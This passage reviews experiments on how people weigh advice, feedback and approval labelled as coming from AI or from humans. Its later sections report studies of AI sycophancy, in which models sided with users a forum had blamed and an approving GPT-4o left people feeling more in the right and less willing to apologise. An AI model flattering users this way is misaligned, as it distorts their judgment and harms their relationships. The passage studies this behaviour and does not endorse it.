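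After seeing the model perform, most people bet on the human, even though they had about equal confidence in the two. This may be because they expected humans to improve. They rated humans as better at learning from mistakes and getting better with practice, and the model as better at weighing information consistently.

Later work by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, described in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, suggests another reason. People may accept the wider spread of human forecasts, including some very bad ones, to get a higher chance of a very good one. This does not fit the airline studies well, because participants there thought the model was more likely than the human to be exactly right.

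### Why the two findings are compatible

The experiments behind algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion measured different effects, though the two terms sound like opposite claims about human nature. Logg and colleagues measured the effect of a label by comparing two labels on the same advice, among people who knew nothing about its past accuracy. Dietvorst and colleagues measured the effect of a track record by comparing people who had seen a model's results with people who had not.

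The two sets of experiments largely agree where they overlap. People in the 2015 studies given no performance information either preferred the model or were indifferent between it and the human. The airline experiment in which 66% chose the algorithm over themselves used the 2015 materials without the practice round.

The measures differ too. Someone who would give a model's prediction a weight of 0.4 is using it a good deal, but if she must stake ten bonuses on either the model's predictions or her own, she may well choose her own and appear to have rejected the model. Logg and colleagues mention later research in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could adjust its output. Chatbot users can nearly always do this, so the bicycle-shop owner can accept the chatbot's opinion of her prices and ignore its opinion of her location.

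Both findings may apply to her at different times. When she first asks about the plan, she has no record of the chatbot's judgments, much like someone reading the 163-pound estimate. If she later catches it in a mistake, she is closer to the people who saw the model make errors. But those people learned the right answer within seconds, 15 times in a row, while she may not find out for years that a verdict on a business plan was wrong. This kind of aversion would therefore give her little protection against a chatbot that misjudges plans. She would be more likely to lose faith in it over a small mistake she can check, such as a wrong address.

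### How far one success or failure changes expectations

People often do not change what they expect of an AI, even when they learn immediately that it was wrong. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI assistance for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. On each of 30 trials, participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it and learned whether it was right. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right in future.

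The researchers compared these reports with a benchmark for how much a rational person would learn. Suppose someone expects the AI to be right 70% of the time, and believes this as firmly as if they had seen it get seven out of ten answers right. After one more answer, their expectation should fall to 64% (seven out of eleven) if the answer was wrong, or rise to 73% (eight out of eleven) if it was right. On average, people's reports moved in the correct direction but only about half as far as the benchmark (a slope of 0.494), so the person in this example would drop to about 67% after a wrong answer.

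Few people behaved like this average. In 67.3% of the 7,200 trials, people did not change their report. When they did, it moved nearly as far as the benchmark, with a slope of 0.949. That slope needs caution, because leaving out the unchanged reports is bound to make the rest look more responsive. People may also have changed their minds slightly without bothering to move the slider.

Participants were more likely to change their estimate of the AI's accuracy after a more surprising result. When results were equally surprising, they were somewhat less likely to change it if the AI had been right than if it had been wrong. Some participants never moved the slider in 30 trials, though they saw results just as surprising as the others did. By the end of a task, their estimates differed from the AI's true accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for everyone else.

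The experiment had no human adviser, so it cannot show whether people judge an AI's errors more harshly than a person's. Its results make it unlikely that one visible mistake usually destroys trust in a machine. An average loss of confidence like the one in the admissions study could occur because a minority lose much of their confidence while most people's stays about the same.

### Where people prefer a machine

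These experiments used a handful of tasks. In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants, including both the 2015 and the 2019 papers. They proposed that people prefer AI to humans only when AI seems more capable than humans at the task and the task does not seem to need tailoring to the individual. Where both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50 (0.37 to 0.63).

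MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) cites fraud detection and sorting large datasets as tasks that meet both conditions. People resist AI in tasks such as therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. Co-author Jackson Lu attributes this to people's wish to see themselves as unique, which makes them doubt that a machine can grasp their particular situation. The doubt can persist despite evidence that the AI is skilled. For example, patients often prefer a human doctor even when an AI system identifies skin cancer more accurately, according to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025).

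The table splits the result into the four possible combinations, using figures from the paper's supplement that leave out eight extreme results. Positive numbers mean people preferred AI. The last column gives the range that should contain the true effect in a new study four times out of five.

| AI seems more capable | Tailoring seems necessary | Average preference | Effects pooled | Range for a new study |
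|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | 106 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | 27 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | 181 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | 92 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

The ranges are wide, and three of the four include zero, so even in a task that meets both conditions, a new study could well find that people prefer humans. The two conditions predict the average of many studies much better than the result of any single study.

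A simpler theory, that people trust machines with logic and humans with feelings, explained the results less well. When the researchers grouped the tasks by how analytical and how emotional they were, people did not clearly prefer AI in any group. Where AI seemed capable, people did not turn against it just because the task involved emotions.

The meta-analysis also pools different kinds of outcome. Some studies measured how far people followed advice, but others measured how fair a hiring system seemed or how much people trusted a robot, so a preference of 0.27 cannot be converted into a weight of advice. Appreciation was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour. Similarly, Maier and colleagues found that people rated an AI chatbot's advice more highly than a human's but did not donate differently. The newest papers in the meta-analysis date from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.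 If AI now seems more capable at many tasks, some of those tasks may now belong in a different row of the table.

### A proof, a business plan and a poem

None of these studies tested how people react to a judgment of their own proof, plan or poem, so what follows is inference. The inference depends on which human the machine is compared with. A student may think a chatbot is more capable than a classmate but less so than a professor.

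A proof comes closest to meeting both conditions. It is valid or invalid whoever wrote it, so a judgment of it needs little tailoring to the author, and many people associate machines with mathematics. An amateur who cannot check a difficult step is also in the kind of situation where people rely most on advice. People will therefore probably give a machine's verdict on a proof more weight than a peer's. An author who finds an error in the machine's verdict, which in mathematics can sometimes take only minutes, will probably give it somewhat less weight.

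The business plan is harder to classify. The shop owner may believe that a chatbot knows more about business than her friend does. But she may also feel that her plan depends on her town, her savings and her skill with bicycles, and that a machine can't account for these. In that case the meta-analysis predicts that she will prefer her friend's opinion, although that row of the table is based on only 27 effects. Many of the systems in the pooled studies also gave everyone the same kind of output. A chatbot can ask about her town and mention it in the reply, which might make its verdict feel tailored even if the judgment is generic.

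If the poet doesn't believe a machine can judge poetry at all, both relevant rows predict that she will prefer human readers. If she believes it can, her preference should depend on whether she wants a reader who understands her in particular.

The weight a poet gives a chatbot's judgment may also depend on what she asks. People readily accepted an algorithm's forecast of which songs others would like. If she asks whether a magazine's editor would accept her poem, she is also asking for a forecast of what someone else will like, and she may give the answer more weight than if she had asked the same chatbot whether the poem is good.

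## The same feedback on a person's own work labelled as AI, teacher or peer

Most research on feedback comes from education and management, where people receive comments on a piece of writing, code or work performance. Receiving such comments is closer to the bicycle-shop owner's situation than guessing a stranger's weight is, particularly when the work is the reader's own. But comments rarely contain a number that readers can move their own estimate towards, so these experiments do not measure weight of advice. Researchers record how useful people find the comments, what they correct, how long they work and how able they feel afterwards. Many of the experiments also compare the AI with a teacher or manager, who has more authority than a peer.

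### Guessing who wrote the feedback

Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Expert or Peer?*, showed 273 trainee teachers at a German university a learning goal for a maths lesson about Pythagoras's theorem. The goal had three faults, including that it combined several goals in one sentence. Each trainee read one of 30 unlabelled comments on it, ten by experts, ten by fellow trainees and ten by ChatGPT, all written to the same instructions. The trainees guessed whether an AI, an expert or a peer had written their comment, rated it as if it were about their own work, and rewrote the goal.

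Every comment therefore had an actual source and a believed source, and the two often differed. Trainees correctly identified the source of only 36% of ChatGPT's comments, when random guessing would have given 33%. They did somewhat better with comments by experts (41%) and peers (46%). The table shows how useful trainees found the comments on a ten-point scale, grouped by actual and believed source.

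| Source | Rating when it wrote the comment | Rating when readers thought it had |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 7.52 | 5.87 |
| Expert | 7.24 | 7.91 |
| Peer | 5.98 | 7.00 |

Readers rated the AI's comments highest on average, but rated the comments they believed came from an AI lowest. Readers who thought a person had written ChatGPT's comments rated them about 1.5 points more useful than readers who guessed correctly, after adjusting for quality, age and gender.

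Jacobsen and colleagues argue that differences between messages cannot explain this gap, because all of these comments came from the same pool. But the researchers did not randomly assign readers' beliefs about who wrote the comments, so some readers may have concluded that a machine wrote a comment because they found it useless.

The same difficulty affects the finding that trainees credited good feedback to experts. The paper originally reported that trained coders rated comments credited to experts higher in quality than comments credited to an AI or a peer. Readers who expect experts to give good feedback may take good feedback as a sign of an expert. Similarly, Petty and colleagues' students rated a speaker as better qualified after hearing strong arguments. But the source that trainees credited accounted for only about 3% of the variation in comment quality, and a revised version of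 the paper describes the difference as not significant. According to the revision, the trainees used unreliable cues such as the length of the comment.

Trainees acted on 52% of the faults that ChatGPT's comments identified, compared with 45% for the experts' comments and 42% for the peers'. Their beliefs about who had written a comment made no detectable difference, nor did their opinion of it. Only the coders' rating of a comment's quality predicted how much the trainees corrected. This is partly because the coders counted specific criticism and concrete suggestions as quality, and a reader can act on these whoever wrote them. A positive tone was associated with higher ratings but not with more corrections.

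The task also left little room for beliefs about the source to matter. Trainees were instructed to follow the comment's suggestions rather than their own ideas, and they could see the comment on the screen while they wrote. The bicycle-shop owner, by contrast, can ignore advice from a source she does not respect. The trainees also had no pride invested in the goal, since none of them had written it. The analysis of corrections covered only 160 of the trainees.

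### Feedback from real peers on students' own work

Weidlich, Gotsch and colleagues (2025), in *Teacher, peer, or AI?*, studied 90 students at the University of Zurich who were revising their own graded assignments. A week after handing in a first draft, each student received comments from a teacher, a fellow student or a GPT-4 system supplied with the course materials. All three sources used the same criteria and template, and students did not know which source their comments came from. The experiment therefore measured the effects of the comments themselves and cannot show how labelling the source would have changed them.

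Students rated the fairness of the AI's comments at 8.5 out of 10, the peers' at 8.1 and the teachers' at 6.7. They were most willing to improve their work after comments from a peer. But the teachers' comments led to better arguments than the AI's. After adjustment for the quality of the first draft, the arguments in revised drafts scored 3.04 out of 4 with the teachers' comments and 2.59 with the AI's. On formal matters such as referencing, students scored about 4.65 out of 6 with comments from a peer or a teacher and 4.17 with the AI's. The accuracy of the content improved by similar amounts in all three groups.

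The comments students found fairest were therefore not the ones that helped them most. Weidlich and colleagues suggest that students may have found the peers and the AI less judgmental than the teachers, and that the AI may have been supportive to the point of sycophancy.

A student who gave the AI's feedback more weight than a classmate's because the AI seemed more expert would have made a mistake here, at least about formal quality. The result shows that a peer's feedback can deserve at least as much weight as a machine's, particularly when the peer has just done the same assignment. Newer models may well give better comments than GPT-4 did.

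*Assessing student perceptions and use of instructor versus AI-generated feedback* reports a clearer advantage for teachers. In a programming task, students found an instructor's feedback more useful than ChatGPT's and improved their scores more after receiving it. The instructor and ChatGPT gave different comments, so this result does not show that students responded to the label.

### AI feedback under a human name

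In *Same Feedback, Different Source*, Morris and Maes (2026) isolated the effect of the label by having the same language model write all the feedback. Twenty-five people followed an online tutorial in creative coding (writing short programs that produce pictures). They submitted their own code at four points and received comments tailored to it. Some saw the heading "AI-Generated Feedback", while others read that the comments came from a human teaching assistant called Cass.

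In the module on colour, people with the supposed human assistant spent 18.9 minutes, compared with 7.0 for the others. However, the assistant's comments arrived after about two minutes and the AI's within five seconds. That wait is too short to explain the 12-minute gap directly, but it may have changed how people worked.

The two groups found the comments about equally helpful. Among people who saw the AI label, those who already trusted AI with creative tasks gave much higher ratings (a correlation of 0.85), but high ratings did not lead to more effort. Thinking a machine is competent may therefore make people like its feedback more without making them work harder, though 25 people are too few to settle this.

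In a second paper with the same main title, Morris and Maes (2026) separated the label from the delay. They randomly divided 148 people, most of them beginners, into three groups:

| Label | Wait for feedback | People |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 5 seconds | 49 |
| AI | 60 seconds | 49 |
| Human teaching assistant | 60 seconds | 50 |

Two groups waited a minute for feedback that differed only in whether it was labelled as human or AI, while a third received the same AI-labelled feedback after a shorter wait. People who accepted that a human had reviewed their code spent about 15.8 minutes on each module, compared with 12.4 for those who waited just as long for AI-labelled feedback. The difference was 0.61 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.013. This was above the threshold of 0.01 that the researchers had set in advance because they were testing five measures of behaviour. Among people given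 AI-labelled feedback, the longer wait did not affect how much time they spent, but it led them to write more complex programs, perhaps because it gave them time to think.

Of the 50 people whose feedback was labelled as human, 23 did not believe the label. These 23 wrote shorter and simpler programs than people who had waited equally long for openly AI-written feedback, by about 0.8 standard deviations on each measure. About 26% of them said they had skimmed the comments, compared with 7 to 10% in the other groups.

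Morris and Maes suggest that people lose interest when they suspect that someone is passing off a machine's feedback as a human's. But the loss of interest could also come first, because someone who is bored and skimming may be quicker to doubt that a human is involved. The believers and disbelievers had similar coding experience and attitudes to AI beforehand, but the study had so few people that it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

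This also weakens the main result, which compares only the believers with everyone in the AI-labelled group. The believers spent 0.61 standard deviations more time than that group, and the disbelievers spent 0.70 less. Weighted by the number of people in each group, these differences average to almost zero, so on this rough calculation, telling people that a human had written the feedback made almost no difference to the average time they spent. A human label may increase effort among people who believe it, but the experiment cannot establish that, because people who readily believe such a label may also be harder workers.

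The three groups gave similar helpfulness ratings for comments on both the code and the picture. If people trusted machines on technical questions but not on artistic ones, the AI label should have lowered ratings of the picture comments more than ratings of the code comments, but it had no detectable effect of this kind. This is some evidence against the idea that people necessarily give less weight to a machine's opinion of creative work than to its opinion of technical work. However, the comments on the picture were mostly suggestions, such as trying a different colour, and people may accept suggestions from a source whose judgment of artistic merit they would reject.

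### Why a human label can raise ratings

Students may value human feedback more for the effort behind it than for the person's expertise. In *Human-Labeled Feedback Signals More Investment*, 282 US college students received the same feedback, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human instructor. Those who saw the instructor label found the feedback more useful, more personally relevant and easier to act on. They also thought its source had invested more in it. This perceived investment statistically explained the differences in usefulness and ease of action, but beliefs about AI's competence did not.

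On this account, a student could consider an AI highly expert and still value its comments less because giving them took it no effort. This explanation has weaker evidence than the label effect, because the researchers assigned the labels but not the students' impressions of investment. Students who liked the message for some other reason may have inferred that its author put effort into it. The label also made no detectable difference to how much students engaged with the revision task.

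The label had larger effects in a workplace experiment, at least on what people said they would do. Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026), in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, asked 192 Hungarian employees to imagine receiving a performance review that praised them for meeting deadlines and advised them to pay more attention to joint discussions. The wording was always the same, but the researchers gave four descriptions of how the supervisor had produced it. The table shows average answers on seven-point scales.

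| How the supervisor produced the review | Intention to correct the fault | Likelihood of asking the supervisor for help | Effect on the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote it personally | 6.02 | 5.31 | 4.69 |
| Wrote it, then refined it with AI | 5.56 | 4.82 | 4.22 |
| Checked and approved an AI's text | 5.18 | 4.57 | 3.98 |
| Sent an AI's text unchanged | 4.43 | 3.43 | 3.23 |

A review that the supervisor had written and then refined with AI did about as well as a purely human one, since the differences between the two could be due to chance. Participants' general anxiety about AI did not explain the pattern. Only 64% of participants could later say correctly how the supervisor had produced the review, and the effects were larger among those who could.

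Describing the review as AI-written also suggested that the supervisor had not bothered to write any of it. Employees may have resented that without doubting the AI's judgment. The bicycle-shop owner has no such reason for resentment when she opens a chatbot herself, so she may not discount its feedback in the same way. Marót and colleagues also acknowledge that the effect may be smaller for real employees, because the label was so prominent and the situation was imagined.

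Labelling feedback as human does not always help. In *Quality counts?*, 173 university students rated better and worse feedback labelled as coming from either an educator or a language model. They preferred the better feedback and showed no bias towards either source. Jacobsen and colleagues mention another study of second-language writers, in which those who believed their feedback came from an automated system wrote better than those who assumed it came from a teacher.

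These results need not conflict with algorithm appreciation, because Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm with ordinary participants. In the labelled feedback experiments, the human was an instructor, an assistant or a supervisor. All of them had more authority than ordinary participants, and the supervisor could also be expected to know the person's work.

Like stated trust, ratings of feedback poorly predict how people use it. Labelling feedback as the instructor's raised ratings of its usefulness but had no detectable effect on revision. The coders who believed their assistant was human worked longer but did not rate the comments significantly higher.

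### A colleague's verdict and an algorithm's

One recent experiment compared an AI label with a true peer label, although the participants judged pupils' work, not their own. As *The harsh verdict gets a pass* describes, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 practising teachers a piece of work with a recommended grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, which made the recommendation too harsh, and others saw work that deserved a 2, which made it too generous. Half the teachers were told that the recommendation came from a colleague and half that it came from an algorithm.

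When the recommendation was too harsh, teachers' own grades were about 22% further from the correct grade if the recommendation was labelled as coming from an algorithm rather than a colleague. The label made no measurable difference when the recommendation was too generous.

The teachers rated the algorithm's ability below a colleague's in both cases, so their deference did not come from thinking it was an expert. The researchers' explanation is that harshness made the algorithm seem less incompetent. A machine can therefore influence people more than a peer does even if they think it is less able, at least when it is harsh.

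It is unclear whether this applies to people whose own ideas are being judged, because they have more reason to resist a harsh verdict than a teacher has when grading a pupil's work.

### Verdicts on people's own ideas

None of the experiments on creative or business ideas described here compares an AI's verdict on a person's own idea with a peer's. The closest studies test AI verdicts without a peer's, or human verdicts without an AI's.

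Feedback from an AI can change how people judge their own ideas. In *Artificial intelligence enhances human creativity through real-time evaluative feedback*, 554 people online and 36,198 museum visitors solved real-world problems or drew sketches while trained models assessed their work. The feedback made their work more original, partly by changing how original they thought it was. But no group received the same feedback from a peer, so the experiments cannot show whether it mattered that the feedback came from a machine.

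In *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (2025), writers tended to become less confident in their writing ability after critical feedback on one piece of work. Some also received an AI summary that restated the feedback positively, which improved their mood but did not detectably protect their confidence. If the same holds for chatbots, surrounding criticism with praise may make users feel better about the conversation without changing what they conclude about their own talent.

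Working with a person may raise confidence more than working with a machine. PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* describes an experiment in which people felt more creative after doing a set of tasks with another person, but not after doing them with ChatGPT. The human partners were peers, but they produced ideas together rather than judging each other's. The human pairs also did much better on one of the tasks, so their confidence may have risen because they had done well.

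There is good evidence that negative verdicts on business ideas affect what founders do, although it doesn't involve AI. Howell studied 87 competitions for new ventures in 17 US states, some of which told entrants how they had ranked. Howell compared higher- and lower-ranked losers in competitions that did and did not disclose ranks, to separate the effect of learning about a low rank from the effect of having a weaker business. Learning about a low rank made founders considerably more likely to abandon their ventures. Many entrepreneurs therefore appear to treat a bad result as information about their chances, although some persist to prove doubters wrong.

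A chatbot's verdict on a business plan may also be informative. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of research, cites a study in which AI evaluations of start-up plans agreed to some extent with those of experienced investors. The review also warns that an "illusion of objectivity" could lead founders to do less of their own checking, such as talking to customers, but it provides no experiment that tests this.

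Researchers could run the missing experiment without deceiving anyone. They could ask a chatbot and a fellow founder to rate the same business plans independently, then keep only the plans that both rated the same. Each plan's owner would see the shared rating, attributed at random to either the chatbot or the fellow founder, and either attribution would be true. Researchers could then calculate the weight of advice from the owner's own ratings before and after seeing the shared one.

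## The same approval of a person's conduct labelled as AI or human

Praise from a computer can improve people's opinion of their own work even when they know the computer has not judged it. In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people worked on a task with a computer that commented on how they were doing. Some received praise described as sincere, some received praise described as insincere, and the rest received neutral comments. The second group knew that the praise had nothing to do with their work. Yet compared with people who received neutral comments, they felt better, rated their own performance higher and thought more highly of the computer. They responded much like the people who received sincere praise.

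Nass's book *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop* adds that participants thought a flattering computer was as smart as an accurate one, even though the researchers had told them the flattering one could not evaluate them. Perceived expertise may therefore be partly a result of praise, as well as a reason to believe it.

With about 14 people in each group, the 1997 experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed a stronger effect from sincere praise than from flattery. Its conclusion that computers flatter as effectively as people relies on a comparison with earlier research, because the experiment had no human flatterer. Miura and Nittono later ran two experiments in Japan, with 72 and 60 people, in which a computer flattered, criticised or commented neutrally. Flattery made people calmer, but they did not rate the flattering computer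 very highly, and the type of comment did not affect how often they accepted its suggestions.

### How much an AI's approval is worth

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied approval of people's behaviour rather than praise for their work. They first measured how often 11 AI models approve. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had blamed the writer in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them on average.

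Such easy approval deserves little weight. Suppose a man thinks the forum is equally likely to support or blame him. Even if a model approved of everyone the forum would support, its approval should raise his estimate that the forum would support him from 50% to at most 66% (1 ÷ 1.51), because the model would also approve of about 51% of the people the forum would blame.

The forum's verdict is only one possible standard. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a letter in *Science*, accepts that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. It also reports that the researchers' findings held when they used the judgments of online crowdworkers instead of the forum's.

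### Two replies to the same conflict

For their experiments, Cheng and colleagues chose four conflicts in which the forum had blamed the writer but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had not. An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the conflicts in full. In one, a man told his parents and siblings at Christmas that his wife was six weeks pregnant. His brother's wife, who had miscarried three weeks earlier, found out and cried for the rest of the holiday. In another, a 15-year-old girl told her mother, in front of her mother's family, that her aunt was the one who had raised her.

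The researchers used GPT-4o's original replies as the approving versions, then had it write disapproving versions in its own style using the forum's arguments. In the approving reply, the expectant father read that sharing joyful news was natural and that he had tried to be considerate. In the disapproving reply, he read that his timing was inconsiderate and that he could have told his parents privately later. The two replies therefore differed in their arguments as well as their verdicts.

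Participants read about one conflict and imagined being the person who had written the post. They did not know what the forum had decided. After reading one of the replies, they wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they thought they had been in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising.

In the first experiment, all 804 participants knew that an AI had written the reply. Those who read a neutrally worded reply approving of their conduct felt 2.07 points more in the right than those who read a disapproving one, and were 1.34 points less willing to make amends. Giving the replies the warm, casual tone of a close friend made no detectable difference to either result.

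### Approval from another person or an AI

The second experiment, with 801 people, reused the neutrally worded replies, all of which AI had written. The researchers told some participants that another person had written the reply and others that an AI had. The supposed human was not an expert, so the experiment compares a machine with someone close to a peer. The table shows how much approval and the human label each changed people's answers. The two trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

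| What people rated | Effect of approval instead of disapproval | Effect of the human label instead of the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +1.55 | None detected |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.04 | None detected |
| Quality of the reply | +0.90 | +0.64 |
| Trust in the adviser's capability | +0.68 | +0.56 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.68 | +1.09 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.96 | +0.67 |

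People trusted the supposed human more than the AI and thought the reply was better when it was labelled as human, so they had noticed the label. But the label did not detectably change how right they felt, how willing they were to make amends, or how strongly approval affected them.

Approval changed the typical answer. Judging by the percentages in the paper, people who read disapproval rated themselves at about 3.6, slightly in the wrong, while those who read approval rated themselves at about 5.1. In their messages to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after disapproval, compared with 50% after approval.

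Nobody rated their conduct before reading the reply, so the weight of advice cannot be calculated in the usual way. A rough equivalent treats approval as advice to answer 7 and disapproval as advice to answer 1. These are six points apart, so the 1.55-point difference between the groups corresponds to a weight of about 0.26. Treating the verdicts as milder advice, to answer 6 and 2, gives a weight of about 0.39. Both weights are ordinary for advice. The approval was influential because it was so far from the disapproval, not because people gave either unusual weight.

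The label may still have had a small effect. Judging by the width of the paper's confidence intervals, an experiment of this size could easily miss a difference of three or four tenths of a point. Participants were also imagining someone else's conflict, so they had less reason to defend themselves than the real writers did.

### Why lower trust did not protect people

People who trusted the AI less than a human did not resist its approval more, perhaps partly because the trust questions had little to do with whether the reply was right. On the integrity scale, for instance, people judged whether the adviser was genuine and considerate and had goodwill. A reader can doubt that a machine has goodwill and still accept its argument that sharing good news is natural. The label also affected trust in the adviser's integrity about twice as much as trust in its capability, which suggests that people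 doubted the AI's character more than its competence.

Even when trust in the AI was lower, it was not necessarily low. In the first experiment, the people who read the disapproving, neutrally worded reply to the expectant father all knew it came from a machine, yet they rated the AI's capability at about 4.7 out of 7, above the middle of the scale.

Approval also increased trust. In the table, people appear to have rated an approving AI at least as highly on quality and capability as a disapproving human. If the same holds for business plans, the bicycle-shop owner may trust a flattering chatbot as much as a friend who frankly criticizes her plan, even if she would trust the friend more when both gave the same verdict.

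Distrust may also be unable to make up for what a reply leaves out. Approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A sceptical reader can discount the arguments she reads but may never think of the missing ones. The expectant father might suspect flattery and still not consider how his news would sound to someone who had just lost a pregnancy.

The experiment did not test these explanations against each other. But as in Maier and colleagues' donation experiment, people's stated trust did not reliably indicate how much they were influenced. The result also agrees with research in which labelling political messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive.

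### People who saw the adviser as objective

One result in the second experiment suggests that people's beliefs about an adviser can strengthen the effect of its approval. Among participants who saw the adviser as more objective, approval did more to increase their sense of being in the right (an interaction of 0.72) and to reduce their willingness to make amends (−0.52). If people think machines are objective, as the machine heuristic predicts, an AI's approval could have a stronger effect.

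But the researchers measured perceived objectivity after people had read the reply, and did not assign it at random. People may call an adviser objective because they agree with it. Suppose that perceived objectivity has no influence at all and that four people end up with these opinions of their own conduct:

| Reply | Final rating of own conduct | Accepts the verdict? | Calls the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
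| Approving | 6 | Yes | Objective |
| Approving | 4 | No | Biased |
| Disapproving | 2 | Yes | Objective |
| Disapproving | 4 | No | Biased |

The gap between people who read approval and people who read disapproval is four points among those who call the adviser objective and zero among those who call it biased. Approval appears to affect only people who see the adviser as objective, but in this invented example they see it that way because they accepted its verdict. The same pattern could arise if some people are both more easily persuaded and more generous in rating advisers.

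The finding also applies to advisers under both labels. If the machine heuristic mattered here, the AI label would have made the adviser seem more objective, and its approval should therefore have had more effect than under the human label, unless the lower trust in the AI cancelled out the difference. The experiment detected no such difference.

People may also see an AI as objective when it is merely agreeing with them. In participants' written reflections on their conversations or replies, 7% of those who had received approval from an AI called it objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who had received disapproval. Stanford University (2026) suggests that users miss sycophancy partly because the models rarely write that someone is right and tend to use neutral, academic-sounding language. For example, when one user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed,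 the model attributed this to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

Experiments at Georgia Tech give more support to the idea that seeming like a machine adds influence. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* reports that people liked a humanlike AI agent better but followed a robotic one more, including on moral questions such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges you. The researcher, Scott-Sharoni, attributes this to a tendency to see machines as more objective than humans. Cheng and colleagues found no such advantage for machine-like replies, although they tested written replies and Scott-Sharoni's moral experiment used a voice agent. Both Georgia Tech agents were machines, so the experiments do not show whether people would follow a robotic agent more than a person.

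### Conversations about real conflicts

In their third experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o, each writing eight messages. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the person's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. People who talked to the approving version felt 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to make amends than people who talked to the disapproving version. They also trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again.

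These effects are smaller than those for imagined conflicts, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about their own conflicts. But the experiments also used different conflicts and gave the advice in a different form. The researchers chose real conflicts in which either side could have a reasonable case, so the results are not evidence that the approving AI made people's judgments less accurate.

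None of the three experiments included a neutral reply for comparison, because people often took replies meant to be neutral as mild approval. The results therefore show the difference between approval and disapproval, but not how much of it came from approval making people feel more in the right and how much from criticism making them feel less so. For understanding sycophantic chatbots, it would be more useful to compare approval with no advice at all.

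A later experiment used the same kind of conversation to test whether people resist approval when they have reason to doubt it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to the approving version of GPT-4o about a real conflict. Some saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. One banner identified the chatbot as AI, which people probably already knew, and had no detectable effect. Another warned that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong. A third gave the same warning and added that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

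The two warnings made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, by 0.11 standard deviations, and reduced trust in it by 0.11 to 0.18. But they did not detectably reduce people's sense of being in the right or increase their willingness to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that approval may influence people by making them feel understood and cared for, which the warnings did not change. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters others while doubting that it is flattering them.

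This is the closest available test of whether perceived objectivity makes approval more influential, because the researchers assigned the warnings at random. But it is a weak test, because the warnings barely changed how objective the chatbot seemed. Suppose the 0.72 in the earlier experiment was entirely causal and referred to a change of one standard deviation in perceived objectivity. A change of 0.11 would then reduce people's sense of being in the right by only about 0.08 points on the seven-point scale. The researchers designed the experiment to detect effects of 0.15 standard deviations, probably about a quarter of a point.

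The warnings may also have protected people a little, though the experiment makes a large protective effect unlikely. The researchers had decided in advance to call an effect negligible only if the confidence interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For the sense of being in the right, the intervals for the two warnings included reductions of 0.19 and 0.20.

### Compliments from a friendly chatbot

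Flattery can make an already friendly chatbot seem less sincere. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss driverless cars with one of four chatbots. Two adjusted their views towards the user's and complimented what the user wrote, while the other two kept to a balanced position. One chatbot of each kind used warm, enthusiastic language and the other used neutral language. The table shows how authentic people found each chatbot on a seven-point scale.

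| Chatbot's language | Kept to a balanced position | Agreed with and complimented the user |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Flattery, in the form of agreement and compliments, made the warm chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic. Because people who found a chatbot more authentic also tended to trust it more, the researchers concluded that flattery lowered trust in the warm chatbot and raised it in the neutral one. This evidence about trust is indirect, since the researchers did not vary authenticity itself. The difference in how flattery affected authenticity was also only just statistically significant (p = 0.033), with about 56 people per chatbot.

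University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes the result as people sensing that a chatbot was trying too hard to please. One man who talked to the warm, flattering chatbot compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. Similarly, in Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, approval increased trust in the AI's integrity when the reply was neutrally worded, but hardly at all when it was warm and casual. However, approval in the warm tone was no less effective at convincing people that they were in the right.

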